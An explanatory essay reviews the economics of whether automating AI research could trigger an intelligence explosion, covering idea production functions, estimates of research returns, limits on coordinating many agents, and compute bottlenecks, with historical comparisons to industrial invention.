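Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Mechanize, which aims to automate all work, criticised the idea of an intelligence explosion in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Besiroglu said the term was "kind of like calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion". Physical power increased dramatically, but farming, transport, law, finance and cities were changing at the same time, and Besiroglu thinks these changes may have been equally important. Besiroglu expects explosive growth, with smarter AI systems as one of many changes behind it.

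The history supports Besiroglu's doubts about a single cause. Early textile mills used little steam power, and Kelly and colleagues could explain where the mills grew only by combining skill, wages and markets. But the fact that many changes happened at once doesn't prove that each was necessary. For example, urban growth was partly a result of industrialisation, because factories drew people to cities.

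Crafts and Harley's finding also limits what we can infer about AI research from the comparison. Cotton machinery and Cornish engines improved rapidly while most of the economy changed slowly. AI research could likewise speed up before farming, law or transport change much. Besiroglu's argument is stronger as a warning about growth in the whole economy than about the pace of progress in one field.

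Steam power was also useful for fewer kinds of work than intelligence is. A steam engine could pump water or turn a spinning machine, but it could not draft a contract or plan a railway. AI systems may be able to do some of the work that has to accompany better AI, so the other changes would be less of a separate constraint.

### Do institutions decide whether discovery compounds?

cpwalker, in *A Second Industrial Enlightenment* (2026), draws a different lesson from the same history. The essay responds to the prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of "a country of geniuses in a data center". It argues from Mokyr that intelligence alone cannot make discoveries compound. Doubts about AI's creativity also play a part in the argument, but they rest on results up to March 2026, and AI has advanced a great deal in mathematics since then. The argument about institutions does not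 depend on them.

That argument concerns what cpwalker calls the "return channel", through which surprises that engineers and doctors encounter get back to researchers. AI can make existing science easier for them to use, but without this channel they are only applying what is already known, and the gains will run out. In 2020, for example, Toyota engineers found that an experimental battery was failing in a way existing theory had not predicted. Academics at Vanderbilt University used the finding to revise the theory, which led to new design guidelines for batteries. Companies rarely share failures like this, because sharing them could also help competitors.

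Mokyr's history supports the claim that contact between theory and practice is valuable, but gives weaker support to the claim that institutions decide whether progress lasts. Rosenberger and colleagues attribute only part of Britain's lead to access; wages, skill and markets were also important. The chronology also weakens one of the main examples in cpwalker's essay, that Watt's struggle with condensing steam directed the chemist Joseph Black towards latent heat (the heat a substance absorbs when it melts or boils). Black was already teaching the idea before Watt began repairing a model Newcomen engine in 1763.

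The essay is mainly about the natural sciences, where a discovery may depend on a failure in a distant factory or hospital. In much of AI research, feedback is more direct, because an agent that proposes a new training method can run the experiment and read the results itself. Institutions matter more for knowledge that has to pass between companies or come back from customers.

Some of the difficulty remains even within a single laboratory, because surprises are useful only if someone recognises them. When Watt's engine lost steam unexpectedly, he could check the seals and the fuel before looking for a deeper explanation. An AI agent also has to work out whether a strange result is a discovery or a mistake.

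## How progress responds to more researchers and better access to knowledge

The history of industrial takeoff suggests that a large number of inventors, access to knowledge and practical skill all helped, but it does not show how much faster progress would have been with twice as many inventors. Economists study this question with an idea production function, an equation that relates the rate of technical progress to research effort and the existing level of technology. AI forecasters have adopted it to predict what a large population of research agents would achieve.

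### The idea production function

The usual version is:

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology. In AI, it could be how much useful work a laboratory's software gets out of each chip. L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is their basic productivity.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much additional researchers speed up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make A grow twice as fast. If λ is below 1, researchers partly duplicate or obstruct one another's work, which economists call stepping on toes. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, A's growth rate halves each time A doubles.

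*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes two of the models behind this equation. In 1993 Michael Kremer studied population and economic growth over the past million years, and found that the growth rate had been roughly proportional to the number of people alive. In the equation, this means λ = 1 and β = 0. More people had more ideas, the resulting technology supported more people, and growth accelerated.

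The twentieth century did not fit this pattern. As *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* explains, Charles Jones pointed out in 1995 that the population had grown greatly and the share of people doing research had grown even faster, yet economic growth had not sped up. Jones's model allows for both duplicated work and ideas that get harder to find. Technology then grows at a steady rate only if the number of researchers keeps rising:

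steady growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of L

For example, if λ is 0.5, β is 1 and the number of researchers rises by 4% a year, technology improves by 2% a year. If the number of researchers stops rising, growth gradually fades.

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured research effort and its results separately in several industries. They found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite the same study for similar declines in research productivity in agriculture and drug development.

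The chip figures are encouraging for accelerating progress because they show that research can still produce large gains as ideas get much harder to find. The 18-fold increase in research effort is just over four doublings. Over the same four decades or so, chip density doubled about 20 times, or about five times for each doubling of effort.

The evidence that ideas are getting harder to find in AI is weaker. *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?* looks at 5,186 papers from 12 long-standing journals and conferences, plus 1,422 well-cited preprints, published up to 2023. The average number of authors and references per paper rose over time, which could mean researchers need more knowledge to make progress. But a commenter on the post objected that academics may be under more pressure to publish, and can write more papers by collaborating.

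### A thousand times the researchers

The value of λ matters a lot when the number of researchers rises sharply. The table shows how many times faster A would grow at first.

| Increase in researchers | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 100 times | 4 | 10 | 100 |
| 1,000 times | 8 | 32 | 1,000 |

The bottom row is relevant to some forecasts. Chan and colleagues expect that once AI systems match expert researchers at about today's running costs, a single leading developer's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Leading companies now employ thousands of researchers.

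A one-time increase in the number of researchers speeds up progress only temporarily. Suppose A grows by 10% a year, λ is 0.5 and β is 1. Having 100 times as many researchers raises A's growth rate to 100% a year. By the time A has risen tenfold, ideas are ten times harder to find and the growth rate is back to 10%. The laboratory has much better technology, but it needs still more researchers to keep growth from slowing.

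The historical record provides little information about λ on its own. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that technology has no natural units, so data on past growth can determine only certain ratios. In the equation above, the ratio is λ divided by β. The same history would fit a λ of 0.3 with a β of 0.25, or a λ of 0.9 with a β of 0.75, because both ratios are 1.2. But a thousandfold increase in researchers would make progress 8 times faster in the first case and about 500 times faster in the second.

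The equation also treats researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli points out that it implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. A hundred thousand mediocre agents might therefore achieve much less than the equation predicts, however well they share their results.

### Where sharing and density enter

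If sharing saves every team from repeating known failures, it raises δ in this equation by the same proportion for small and large populations.

If sharing helps researchers divide up the work, it raises λ, and the benefit grows with the size of the group. Raising λ from 0.3 to 0.4 makes a group of 100 researchers about 1.6 times as productive and a group of 100,000 about 3.2 times as productive.

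Easier access to knowledge can also leave more time for research, as in Rosenberger and colleagues' model of Britain and France. If the extra time raises the effective number of researchers by 20%, progress speeds up by about 10% when λ is 0.5.

Researchers who work close together learn more from one another, which raises δ. But they are also more likely to try the same thing, which lowers λ. Studies of inventors and scientists measure some of these effects, though none estimates λ directly.

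### Clusters, libraries and a scientific boycott

Enrico Moretti's *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (2021) used American patents from 1971 to 2007 to test whether inventors produce more when they have more colleagues nearby. Moretti defined a cluster as the inventors in one field in one city. He followed individuals as they moved or their clusters changed size, rather than simply comparing Silicon Valley's inventors with less talented people elsewhere.

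Clusters that were 10% larger produced about 0.66% more patents per inventor per year. If this relationship holds for much larger changes, doubling a cluster's size would raise each inventor's output by about 5%, and making it ten times larger would raise it by about 16%.

Moretti also studied Rochester, New York, where Kodak's decline after 1996 cut the high-tech cluster roughly in half. By 2007, the productivity of local inventors outside Kodak had fallen by about 21% compared with inventors in other cities. The average relationship between cluster size and productivity predicts a fall of only about 4%. Losing nearby inventors may lower productivity more than gaining them raises it, or Kodak's collapse may have damaged the city in other ways.

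Even the 16% gain is per inventor, so it comes on top of the gain from having more inventors. A cluster ten times larger would produce between 11 and 12 times as many patents, as if λ were slightly above 1. But some of the extra patents may have gone to local inventors who beat people in other cities to the same idea, and those patents add less to national progress than to the local count.

Access to written knowledge has effects of a similar size. Before the internet, reading American patents often meant travelling to a library that held copies. *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation* (Jeffrey Furman, Markus Nagler and Martin Watzinger, 2021) studies the libraries that opened between 1975 and 1997. After a library opened, local patenting rose by 8–20% compared with similar regions. Local inventors also drew more on ideas from outside their region, which suggests that the information in the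 patents mattered.

The First World War reduced access to knowledge by cutting scientists off from colleagues in enemy countries, and a boycott of scientists from Germany and its allies continued after the fighting ended. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) compares scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with those who had relied on leading research from home. After 1914, the first group published fewer papers in top journals and produced less work that earned Nobel nominations.

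Productivity fell twice as much among scientists who had relied on the top 1% of research as among those who had relied on the top 3%. Reliable access to a few outstanding results may therefore be more valuable than access to everything, and an AI agent that reads a hundred thousand experiment logs still has to identify the important ones.

### How far apart inventors work

Neighbours in a city may work on unrelated problems, so physical distance is only a rough guide to who can learn from whom. In *Spreading Out Across Expanding Idea Space*, Ganguli, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how similar inventions are by using language models to compare the claims in more than 11 million American patents from 1836 to 2023. They found that inventions have become steadily less alike.

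Records of inventors claiming the same invention support this finding. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed for a telephone patent on 14 February 1876. The patent office called such cases interferences, and in the nineteenth century they involved up to one in twenty patents. The rate has since fallen by more than 98%.

This check is important because the results of the text analysis depend heavily on the method. An older technique based on word frequencies shows inventions becoming more alike. Ganguli and colleagues chose between methods partly by testing which ones identified inventions that patent examiners had judged identical.

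In one economic model, reaching the frontier of knowledge becomes more expensive over time. Inventors respond by moving further apart, where each can serve a larger market and afford more research. They duplicate each other's work less often, but they also learn less from one another. In the model, this spreading out accounts for about 40% of the long-run decline in American research productivity. That estimate depends on the model's assumptions, but it suggests that ideas may seem harder to find partly because inventors are working too far apart to help one another.

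Research agents could still face this problem even if they read one another's results instantly. A method for compressing images may be of no use to an agent scheduling work across chips. Putting all the agents on similar problems would make their results more useful to one another, but would also bring back the risk of collisions. That risk is probably higher for copies of one model because they share biases.

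### Small gains from access, large forecasts for AI

The measured effects of access and density are much smaller than the speedups that forecasters expect from AI. A new patent library raised local patenting by at most a fifth, and a cluster ten times larger raised each inventor's output by about a sixth. Chan and colleagues calculate that full automation could make AI progress ten times faster within about 18 months, if research stays as productive as it has been and no other bottleneck appears. Matching that speedup would take about 13 compounding improvements of 20%.

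These studies counted patents and papers, which are not the same as progress. They also measured changes for people who already had books, colleagues and journals, so they may understate how much sharing helps inventors who have none of these. But AI researchers already share a great deal, so more sharing would probably bring them similarly modest gains. The forecasts of large speedups depend mainly on a huge increase in the number of researchers and on a feedback loop that keeps increasing it.

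### When software adds researchers

In most industries, better technology does not directly produce more researchers. In AI it can, because software that needs half as much computing power lets a laboratory run twice as many agents on the same chips. If AI systems do all the research, the number of researchers is the stock of chips, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software, A. Putting C × A in place of L gives:

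growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

With a fixed stock of chips, growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, because each improvement then adds researchers faster than ideas get harder to find. If λ is smaller, growth slows.

Eth and Davidson explain this with a simple example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can run two researchers. Each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last in one scenario, and only 1.5 times as many in the other.

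| Doubling | Researchers | Papers needed if ideas get harder quickly | Months taken | Papers needed if ideas get harder slowly | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

In the first scenario, progress fizzles out. In the second, each doubling comes faster than the last, and efficiency would become infinite after eight months if nothing interfered. The tipping point is where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the one before.

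No real process would become infinite. Ord shows that progress can become infinite by a particular date only if each trip around the feedback loop, in which an AI system improves its successor and the successor takes over, takes less and less time, approaching zero. If every trip takes at least a week, progress can still accelerate dramatically, but it remains finite at any date. Ord also points out that the model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour and leaves out increases in AI systems' intelligence, which could speed up research further.

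Eth and Davidson measure the strength of the loop by r, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of all the research ever done on it. In the equation, r corresponds to λ divided by β, so progress accelerates if r is above 1. "Software" here includes new abilities as well as efficiency. An improvement in ability counts as one doubling if it helps research as much as having twice as many agents would.

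At first, r matters less than how fast the process starts. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month. If r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software still improves about 30-fold in just under a year. If r is 3, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

With a faster start, progress could be rapid at first even if it later slowed. If the first doubling took three days and r were 0.9, the first year would bring about five years' worth of progress at the pace Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025. The second year would bring about a year and a half's worth, and the third about one year's worth.

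### Estimates of the returns to research

To estimate r, researchers usually compare how fast software has improved with how fast the research effort has grown. In Tadepalli's figures, the efficiency of running AI models rises about 2.5-fold a year (1.33 doublings), while research staff at leading laboratories grow about 2.4-fold (1.24 doublings). Dividing 1.33 by 1.24 gives an r of 1.07. If efficiency rose 2.2-fold a year instead, r would be about 0.9 and progress would eventually slow.

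Tadepalli compares this result with earlier estimates, including those of Ege Erdil and colleagues, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, and Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*

| Source | Evidence | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
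| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | none given | 1–4 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below 1. Eth and Davidson lower their own range to about 0.5–2 for a period with a fixed stock of chips. Davidson and Houlden put a 60% chance on a software intelligence explosion producing more than three years of AI progress, at the current pace, in one year.

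There are several reasons to distrust any single estimate. Much of the evidence concerns the cost of training a model to a given standard, but the feedback loop depends on the cost of running the finished model. Counting researchers ignores changes in their quality and the growing supply of chips for experiments. Eth and Davidson think new abilities have mattered more than efficiency, but new abilities are hard to measure. If they are right, estimates based only on efficiency may be too low.

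Even a correct estimate for human researchers might be wrong for agents, because it reflects how much humans duplicate one another's work. Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, which makes r 1.2. If agents duplicate more work than humans do and λ falls to 0.45, r drops to 0.9, which is too low to sustain the explosion. If sharing helps agents divide up the work and λ rises to 0.75, r is 1.5.

This makes sharing more important than the modest gains from patent libraries suggest. If sharing only raises δ, it speeds up progress by a fixed proportion but doesn't affect whether progress accelerates. If it raises λ, a fairly small improvement could make progress accelerate when it would otherwise have slowed down.

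Tadepalli adds the condition that AI systems must also take over the remaining human tasks fast enough to keep those tasks from holding up everything else. Tadepalli estimates the pace of this automation from METR's measurements of how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that AI models can complete. On this evidence, automation is probably spreading fast enough, and efficiency is the more likely obstacle. Both conditions hold in 49% of simulations, though Tadepalli warns against treating this as the probability of an explosion. The data are noisy, and the model leaves out the chips needed for experiments.

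### Trammell's limit on parallel research

All these models assume that a laboratory can always speed up progress by adding researchers, although this is inefficient when λ is low. With λ at 0.3, 10^20 researchers would still make progress a million times as fast as one researcher.

Trammell argues that today's engineers could not double a robot factory's productivity in the next ten minutes, however many of them joined it. They would have to find possible improvements, install them, test them and probably repeat the process several times. A good simulator might let them test many changes at once, but without one, extra engineers would have to wait.

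Trammell therefore adds an input called parallelization technology, meaning the tools and methods for dividing up research, coordinating it and combining the results. Software that manages teams of agents is one example. A simplified version of the new equation is:

growth rate of A = δ × (the smaller of L and P)^λ × A^(−β)

P is the number of researchers that the available tools can keep usefully busy. If a laboratory has 100,000 agents but can coordinate only 5,000, another 100,000 agents add nothing. Furnace building set a similar limit in Cleveland.

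Trammell distinguishes three cases. If P grows at least as fast as the number of researchers, the standard result still holds. If P grows somewhat more slowly, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If P grows only just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, there is no explosion, though progress may still be faster than before.

The differences between these cases can be small. The table uses the simplified equation with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5. It assumes that each doubling of software efficiency doubles the number of agents and that P is already the limit.

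| Increase in P each time software doubles | Change in the growth rate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | +7% | Explosion at the standard pace |
| 1.9 times | +4% | Slower explosion |
| 1.78 times | none | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.5 times | −10% | Growth slows |

With these numbers, P has to grow nearly as fast as the population of agents for progress to accelerate. If r were higher, coordination could lag further behind population growth and progress would still accelerate.

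Historical evidence cannot easily show whether coordination will keep up. Trammell thinks P has usually grown fast enough that the main limit was a shortage of researchers. If so, historical estimates of r would apply when researchers are scarce, but not when a laboratory suddenly has more than it can use. In Trammell's model, an r below 1 would still rule out an explosion on fixed inputs, but an r above 1 would no longer be enough to predict one.

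This gap in the evidence is more serious because the coming increase in researchers is so large. OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year, according to the estimate Tadepalli uses. At that rate, a thousandfold increase would take about eight years, but a laboratory with enough chips might achieve it in months.

### Replies to Trammell

AI agents may be easier to coordinate than people. Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to get in each other's way less than human researchers do, because a laboratory can copy them and let them share databases in a way that people cannot share memories. Trammell also expects a one-time jump from this, so they disagree only about whether the limit would keep rising as the number of AI researchers grew.

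Part of the human penalty may also come from recruitment, because an expanding field may have to hire less able people. Doubling the number of researchers then less than doubles the talent. Ganguli and colleagues cite recent work by Ekerdt and Wu that finds this effect in measured research productivity. The millionth copy of a model is as able as the first, so λ could be higher for agents than for people even if agents duplicated just as much work.

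A laboratory could also use its computing power to run fewer agents faster, as far as its hardware allows. With λ at 0.5, 100 times as many agents make progress 10 times faster. Ten times as many agents, each thinking 10 times as fast, would make progress about 32 times faster, because there are fewer agents to coordinate. This works only where thinking is the bottleneck, since a faster agent still has to wait for its experiments.

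Trammell acknowledges that agents could speed up research without growing in number. They might get better at choosing which ideas to pursue, and they would not leave to found competing companies, as human researchers often do. In the simplified equation, better judgement could appear as a higher δ, which would help even after the number of useful agents had reached its limit. If judgement kept improving with each generation, progress could accelerate with a constant number of agents.

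The standard models assume unlimited parallel work, but they can be useful even if that assumption eventually fails. Ord makes the same point about models that predict infinite progress. If tools could coordinate a million agents well, the limit on parallel work might not matter until AI had already improved enormously, but if they could coordinate only a few thousand, it would matter almost immediately, because leading laboratories already employ that many people.

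## Whether compute and experiments cap the speedup

AI researchers test most of their ideas by running experiments on chips, much as Cleveland's ironmasters tested ideas by building new furnaces. Chips and furnaces are both expensive, and Allen thought that investment in furnaces limited how fast Cleveland could invent. If chips limit AI research in the same way, a hundred thousand research agents would soon have more good ideas than they could test.

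The comparison works best for total capacity, because extra agents add no chips and compete with experiments for the existing ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. It also cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training runs of its models.

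The comparison is weaker for individual experiments, mostly in ways that favour AI. A furnace tied up its owner's money in one design for years, whereas a chip can run two different experiments in a day, and researchers can stop a run that is going badly. They can also try an idea on a small model first, while an ironmaster would probably have learned little from a furnace six feet tall. AI experiments don't need a simulator because they are already computations.

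Better software also lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips. If a new method halves the computing power needed to train a model, they can run twice as many experiments of that kind. In ironmaking, by contrast, a better furnace design did not give an ironmaster more furnaces to experiment with.

### When researchers can replace compute

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. It is low for a taxi firm with 50 cars, which gains little from hiring a thousand drivers, and high for a firm that can dig a ditch with either ten labourers or one machine.

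A standard formula for this is the constant-elasticity function. With equal weights on compute and researchers, it is:

research output = (½ × C^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

C is research compute and L is the number of researchers, both relative to today, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity. Economists call the inputs complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. At exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of C × L.

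The table shows how many times research output rises if compute stays fixed.

| Elasticity | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times the researchers | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | no limit |

The ceiling is easiest to see when the elasticity is 0.5, which makes the formula 1 ÷ (½ ÷ C + ½ ÷ L). If C stays at 1 while L grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but the first stays at ½, so output can never pass 2.

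The ceiling also depends on the weights. If compute had a weight of three quarters instead of a half, output could never pass 1.33. Duplicated work would reduce the gains further. If λ were 0.5, a 32-fold rise in research output would speed up progress less than sixfold.

The elasticity makes a modest difference to the speedup with ten times as many researchers, but with a thousand times as many, the speedup can be 2 or 266 depending on the elasticity.

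### Opposite estimates from the same companies

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The method relies on price changes, because a company that can easily substitute compute for employees should buy much more compute per employee when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages. If the relative price halves, a company with an elasticity of 2 will use four times as much compute per employee, while one with an elasticity of 0.5 will use only 1.4 times as much.

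As compute became much cheaper, the companies bought so much more of it per employee that the estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labor was 2.58. If that estimate is right, adding many more AI researchers could largely make up for a fixed stock of chips.

But the companies' models were also growing. If the price of computing power halves while the largest models come to need ten times as much of it, an experiment at that size costs five times as much. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate that counts experiments near the size of the largest models instead of raw compute. These experiments became more expensive relative to wages, yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on them, as companies do when their researchers cannot do without something. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate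 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The data are too weak to choose between these answers. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year. The headcounts include operations and product staff. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This is a particular problem for the second version, because a constant ratio implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed.

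The first estimate is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used another method, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the two results as qualitatively similar, but an estimate below 1 implies a ceiling on output. With equal weights, that ceiling would be around 300 times today's output, so falling below 1 matters less in practice than in theory.

If the elasticity is below 1, Whitfill and Wu's model allows a software intelligence explosion only if progress would accelerate even with a fixed team of human researchers. They consider that condition fairly implausible.

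### Davidson's replies

Tom Davidson had already answered an earlier form of the objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Researchers at Epoch AI had cited a study of American factories that estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. Davidson calculated that an elasticity of about 0.7 would cap AI software progress at roughly six times its current pace. Estimates from other parts of the economy imply caps between 2 and about 100 times the current pace.

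Davidson gives several reasons to distrust these figures. The studies typically cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, but AI could raise it by a factor of thousands. They also tend to measure effects within about a year. Over longer periods, firms find new ways of working that make better use of whichever input has become plentiful, and the estimated elasticity moves closer to 1. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks.

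The factory studies also count additional workers, not better or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how fast a company would progress if all its researchers were as good as its best employee, compared with if they were all as good as its median employee. Their median guess was six times as fast.

The most important reply is that researchers need compute only to run experiments. More efficient software lets them run more experiments, so neither input stays fixed. A sceptic could answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models count, and that their number doesn't rise because the largest models keep growing. Davidson points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI chips over the past decade. The world can now run fewer near-frontier experiments than before, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed.

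This is good evidence against an elasticity near zero, though the world's total may be the wrong measure. If the leading companies own a growing share of the chips, they may be able to run as many large experiments as before.

Davidson also considers a ceiling below 10 implausible, because an unlimited supply of excellent researchers could do so much to improve experiments, optimise software and stop unpromising runs early. This is an intuition rather than independent evidence, and Davidson accepts that a sceptic could simply believe in a low ceiling. A further argument is that AI can improve in several ways, and only one of them has to avoid the bottleneck. For example, better scaffolding (the software that organises a model's work) may need few large experiments.

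Davidson's best guess is an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1, in which case compute would probably not stop an explosion in its early stages but could do so later. In the table above, however, having a thousand times as many researchers already produces a speedup of 10 at an elasticity of 0.83 and 32 at an elasticity of 1. Davidson puts a 10–40% chance on the possibility that, within a year and without more hardware, better software improves AI as much as a 100,000-fold increase in training compute would.

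### Whether small experiments are enough

Much of this disagreement depends on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. Whitfill and Wu include a term for this in their model. If researchers can reliably extrapolate from models a thousandth of the full size, the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. A one-time gain would not remove the bottleneck, but agents that kept getting better at extrapolation could keep easing it.

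Some algorithmic gains seem to appear mainly at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and others on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a huge body of text. Gundlach and others found that algorithms became 1.5 times as efficient each year for small models and 2.5 times as efficient for the largest. Over four years, that is a fivefold gain for small models and a 39-fold gain for the largest. Researchers who could run only small experiments would have seen little of the extra gain.

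But Cunningham and colleagues also report that the time needed to train a model to the standard of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026, which they credit to algorithmic progress. That is about 2.5-fold a year, as high as the figure for the largest models. The two findings are hard to reconcile. Small models may improve quickly when enough people compete to improve them, even if the average method helps them less.

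### What AI researchers expected in 2024

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. Interviewers asked them to imagine that each person at their company had 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in research labour. Compute for experiments would keep growing at its usual rate. The copies would run on additional chips, so they would not compete with experiments for compute as real agents do. This scenario went far beyond AI's contribution to AI research in March 2024, which was largely completing short pieces of code.

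Most of the researchers thought that waiting for experiments would be the main constraint. Their estimates still varied widely.

| Researcher | Progress that would normally take | Time needed with the copies | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 4–5 years | 2–2.5 |
| 2 | 5 years | 18 months | 3.3 |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20 |
| 4 | 10 years | 3–4 years | 2.5–3.3 |
| 5 | 10 years | 1–2 years | 5–10 |

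Researcher 4 expected a tenfold speedup at first, with the first three years' worth of progress taking less than four months, before the pace fell. Researcher 5 instead expected a smaller speedup over the first three years than over ten years.

If the weights are equal and nobody duplicates work, a speedup of 2 to 20 times from a 900-fold rise in labour implies an elasticity of substitution between 0.5 and about 0.93. On this reading, all five expected compute to limit progress but disagreed about how soon.

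They disagreed especially about how much time small experiments would save. One thought that running experiments at a smaller scale wherever possible would save about 5% of the time, and another thought it would make the experimental work ten times as fast. One warned that some techniques fail on small models. Training a model on human feedback, for example, might not have improved GPT-2, although it worked for GPT-3 and GPT-4. The interviewers found these five people through their own professional networks, and none had worked with anything like the system they were asked to imagine.

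### SlowCorp

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland ask instead how much worse a company would do with less labour. They compare three imaginary companies, each with the same total compute, equal to 10 million H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) running for a year.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available to staff | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
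| Number of staff | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | nobody above today's median | as at a leading company | all world-class |

AutomatedCorp is an imagined company with 200,000 AI researchers that each work 50 times as fast as a person, so each does 50 years of work in a year. Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to achieve everything SlowCorp could. If cutting labour from NormalCorp's level to SlowCorp's makes progress ten times slower, increasing it by a similar factor should make progress about ten times faster. Greenblatt's best guess for AutomatedCorp is a 20-fold speedup.

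This works only if gains and losses are symmetrical, which roughly means that the elasticity must be close to 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, a tenth of the labour would cut research output to 18% of its normal level, but ten times the labour would less than double it. Greenblatt and Lifland themselves give a similar example. A wheat farm with a hundredth of its usual water would have a terrible harvest, but a hundred times the usual water would hardly help.

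They doubt that AI companies resemble the farm. The compute available to AI researchers has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, so they see no reason to think that today's balance between labour and compute is special. They also imagine aliens who have the same chips but think 50 times more slowly than people. An ordinary human AI company would look a lot like AutomatedCorp to the aliens, who would presumably be wrong to assume that faster researchers would make little difference.

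The growth in compute is weaker evidence than it seems, because the largest models grew at the same time. A laboratory today has far more computing power than one in 2012, but may not be able to run many more experiments at the size of its best model. The thought experiment is more useful as a test of consistency. Anyone who expects SlowCorp to achieve almost nothing and AutomatedCorp to be barely faster than NormalCorp has to explain why extra labour stops helping at about the level companies happen to have now.

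### Measuring the elasticity directly

Cunningham and colleagues consider the existing estimates inconclusive. They suggest that AI companies could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare how much progress each team makes. This would be expensive, so they propose using AI agents instead of human staff, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

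The survey would be cheap but might not be informative. In the constant-elasticity function, doubling the number of researchers raises output by 33% if the elasticity is 0.5, by 41% if it is 1 and by 46% if it is 2, and no manager could reliably tell these apart. A trial with agents could increase labour by much more. With 100 times the labour and the same compute, output would be 2, 10 or 30 times as high at those three elasticities, which even a rough experiment could distinguish.

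Critics of the experimental approach doubt that it is practical and think researchers would learn more by studying which parts of AI research are hard to automate and why. A trial on small models would also not show whether its results apply to the largest ones, and only a company that could afford a frontier-sized training run could check that.

### Experiments that have to wait

A laboratory with unlimited chips would still have to wait for some results. If a training run takes a month, adding agents does not shorten it. If the next experiment depends on its outcome, the agents can prepare for several possible results, but they cannot know which one they will get.

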